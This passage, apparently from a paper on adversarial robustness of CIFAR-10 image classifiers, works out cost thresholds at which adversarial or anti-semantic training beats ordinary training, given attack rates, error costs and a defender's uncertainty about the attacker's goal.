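$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}}+\Delta_{\text{rob}}}.$$

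For the ResNet-18, adversarial training makes fewer errors than ordinary training only if attackers alter more than 22.6% of the images ($13.3/(13.3+45.5)$). Samsinger and colleagues put this threshold at about 17% for Mądry and colleagues' network. They think the realistic share of altered images is much lower, perhaps 1%.

Unlike Raff and colleagues' calculation, the formula treats all errors as equally costly. If an error under attack costs $c$ times as much as an ordinary one and attackers alter a share $p$ of the images, adversarial training of the ResNet-18 is better than ordinary training when

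$$0.455\,p\,c > 0.133\,(1-p).$$

The next table shows how large $c$ has to be. For comparison, the last column repeats the calculation for the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench and an ordinary WideResNet-28-10.

| Share of images that attackers alter | Required cost ratio, ResNet-18 | Required cost ratio, leading network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 292 | 15 |
| 1% | 29 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 0.13 |

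The last column probably understates the clean accuracy lost to robustness, because the ordinary network is smaller and had less training data. Even so, the loss from preparing for the worst case clearly depends on the available network as well as on the threat. Carlini and colleagues accept this kind of reasoning, writing that any loss of clean accuracy may be unacceptable if attacks are very unlikely and the errors they cause do little harm.

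### How sure must the defender be of the attacker's goal?

A defender who expects an anti-semantic attacker can use the same figures to decide whether to rely on that guess. Let $q$ be the probability that the guess is right, and suppose that the attacker otherwise wants any error. On altered images, anti-semantic training gains 6.0 points over adversarial training if the guess is right and loses 12.1 if it is wrong. It does better on average when

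$$6.0\,q > 12.1\,(1-q),$$

which means that $q$ must exceed about 67%.

This threshold doesn't account for unaltered images, on which the anti-semantic network is 5.3 points more accurate. If all errors are equally bad and attackers alter fewer than about 30% of images, that advantage outweighs the loss even when the guess is certain to be wrong. The following table shows which of the three training methods has the lowest expected loss if attackers alter 1% of images.

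| Cost of an error under attack, relative to an ordinary error | Best training method |
|---|---|
| Below 11 | Ordinary |
| 11 to 24 | Ordinary or anti-semantic, depending on $q$ |
| 24 to 43 | Anti-semantic, whatever $q$ is |
| 100 | Anti-semantic if $q$ exceeds 38%, otherwise adversarial |
| 1,000 | Anti-semantic if $q$ exceeds 64%, otherwise adversarial |

At this rate of attack, adversarial training can be the best of the three only if an error under attack does more than 43 times as much harm as an ordinary one. Above that threshold, it is the right choice for a defender who has little idea what the attacker wants.

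Some narrow goals are worse bets. Training a ResNet-18 against a semantic attacker, who wants confusions within the animal or vehicle group, gains 2.9 points over adversarial training if the attacker has that goal and loses 4.8 if not. It also slightly lowers clean accuracy. The defender would therefore have to be at least 62% sure of the attacker's goal for this training to be the better choice, however rare attacks are.

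### Factors that would change the result

These thresholds depend on Ehrenberg and colleagues' accuracy figures, which a stronger test attack might lower, especially for the anti-semantic network. If that network's accuracy against an adversary were 25% instead of 33.4% and the other figures stayed the same, the 67% threshold would rise to 77%. If it were close to certain that the attacker wanted any error, adversarial training could then beat the anti-semantic network from a cost ratio of about 26, but it would still need a ratio of 29 to beat ordinary training. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) argues that researchers often compare attack algorithms by unreliable methods, which makes it hard to choose a better test.

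Attacks outside the perturbation set weaken the case for both adversarial and anti-semantic training. If half of all attacks use visible changes that fool all three networks, the cost ratio at which adversarial training overtakes ordinary training doubles from 29 to 58.

The calculations also count each altered image once, but a real attacker may need only one success. The adversarially trained network has an adversarial accuracy of 45.5%, so an attacker who can try five different photographs has about a 98% chance of causing at least one error, if the outcomes are independent. The network therefore offers little protection if one error is enough to let a burglar into a building.

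The sums also leave out the differences in harm between errors, which a cost matrix would record. If confusions between groups do the most harm, training against them is worth more than one would judge from accuracy alone, even if the attacker would accept any error.

Finally, the share of altered images may depend on the defence. In Samsinger and colleagues' model, a rational attacker goes ahead if his success rate exceeds

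$$\frac{\text{cost of an attack}+\text{penalty for failure}}{\text{gain from success}+\text{penalty for failure}}.$$

Suppose an attack costs one cent, success earns a dollar and failure has no penalty. The attacker will go ahead if more than 1% of his attempts succeed, and none of the three networks keeps his success rate that low. But if each failure also costs him more than about \$1.18, for example because he loses an account, attacking the adversarially trained network no longer pays, even though 54.5% of attempts succeed. The same penalty wouldn't protect the ordinary network, because attacks on it never fail.
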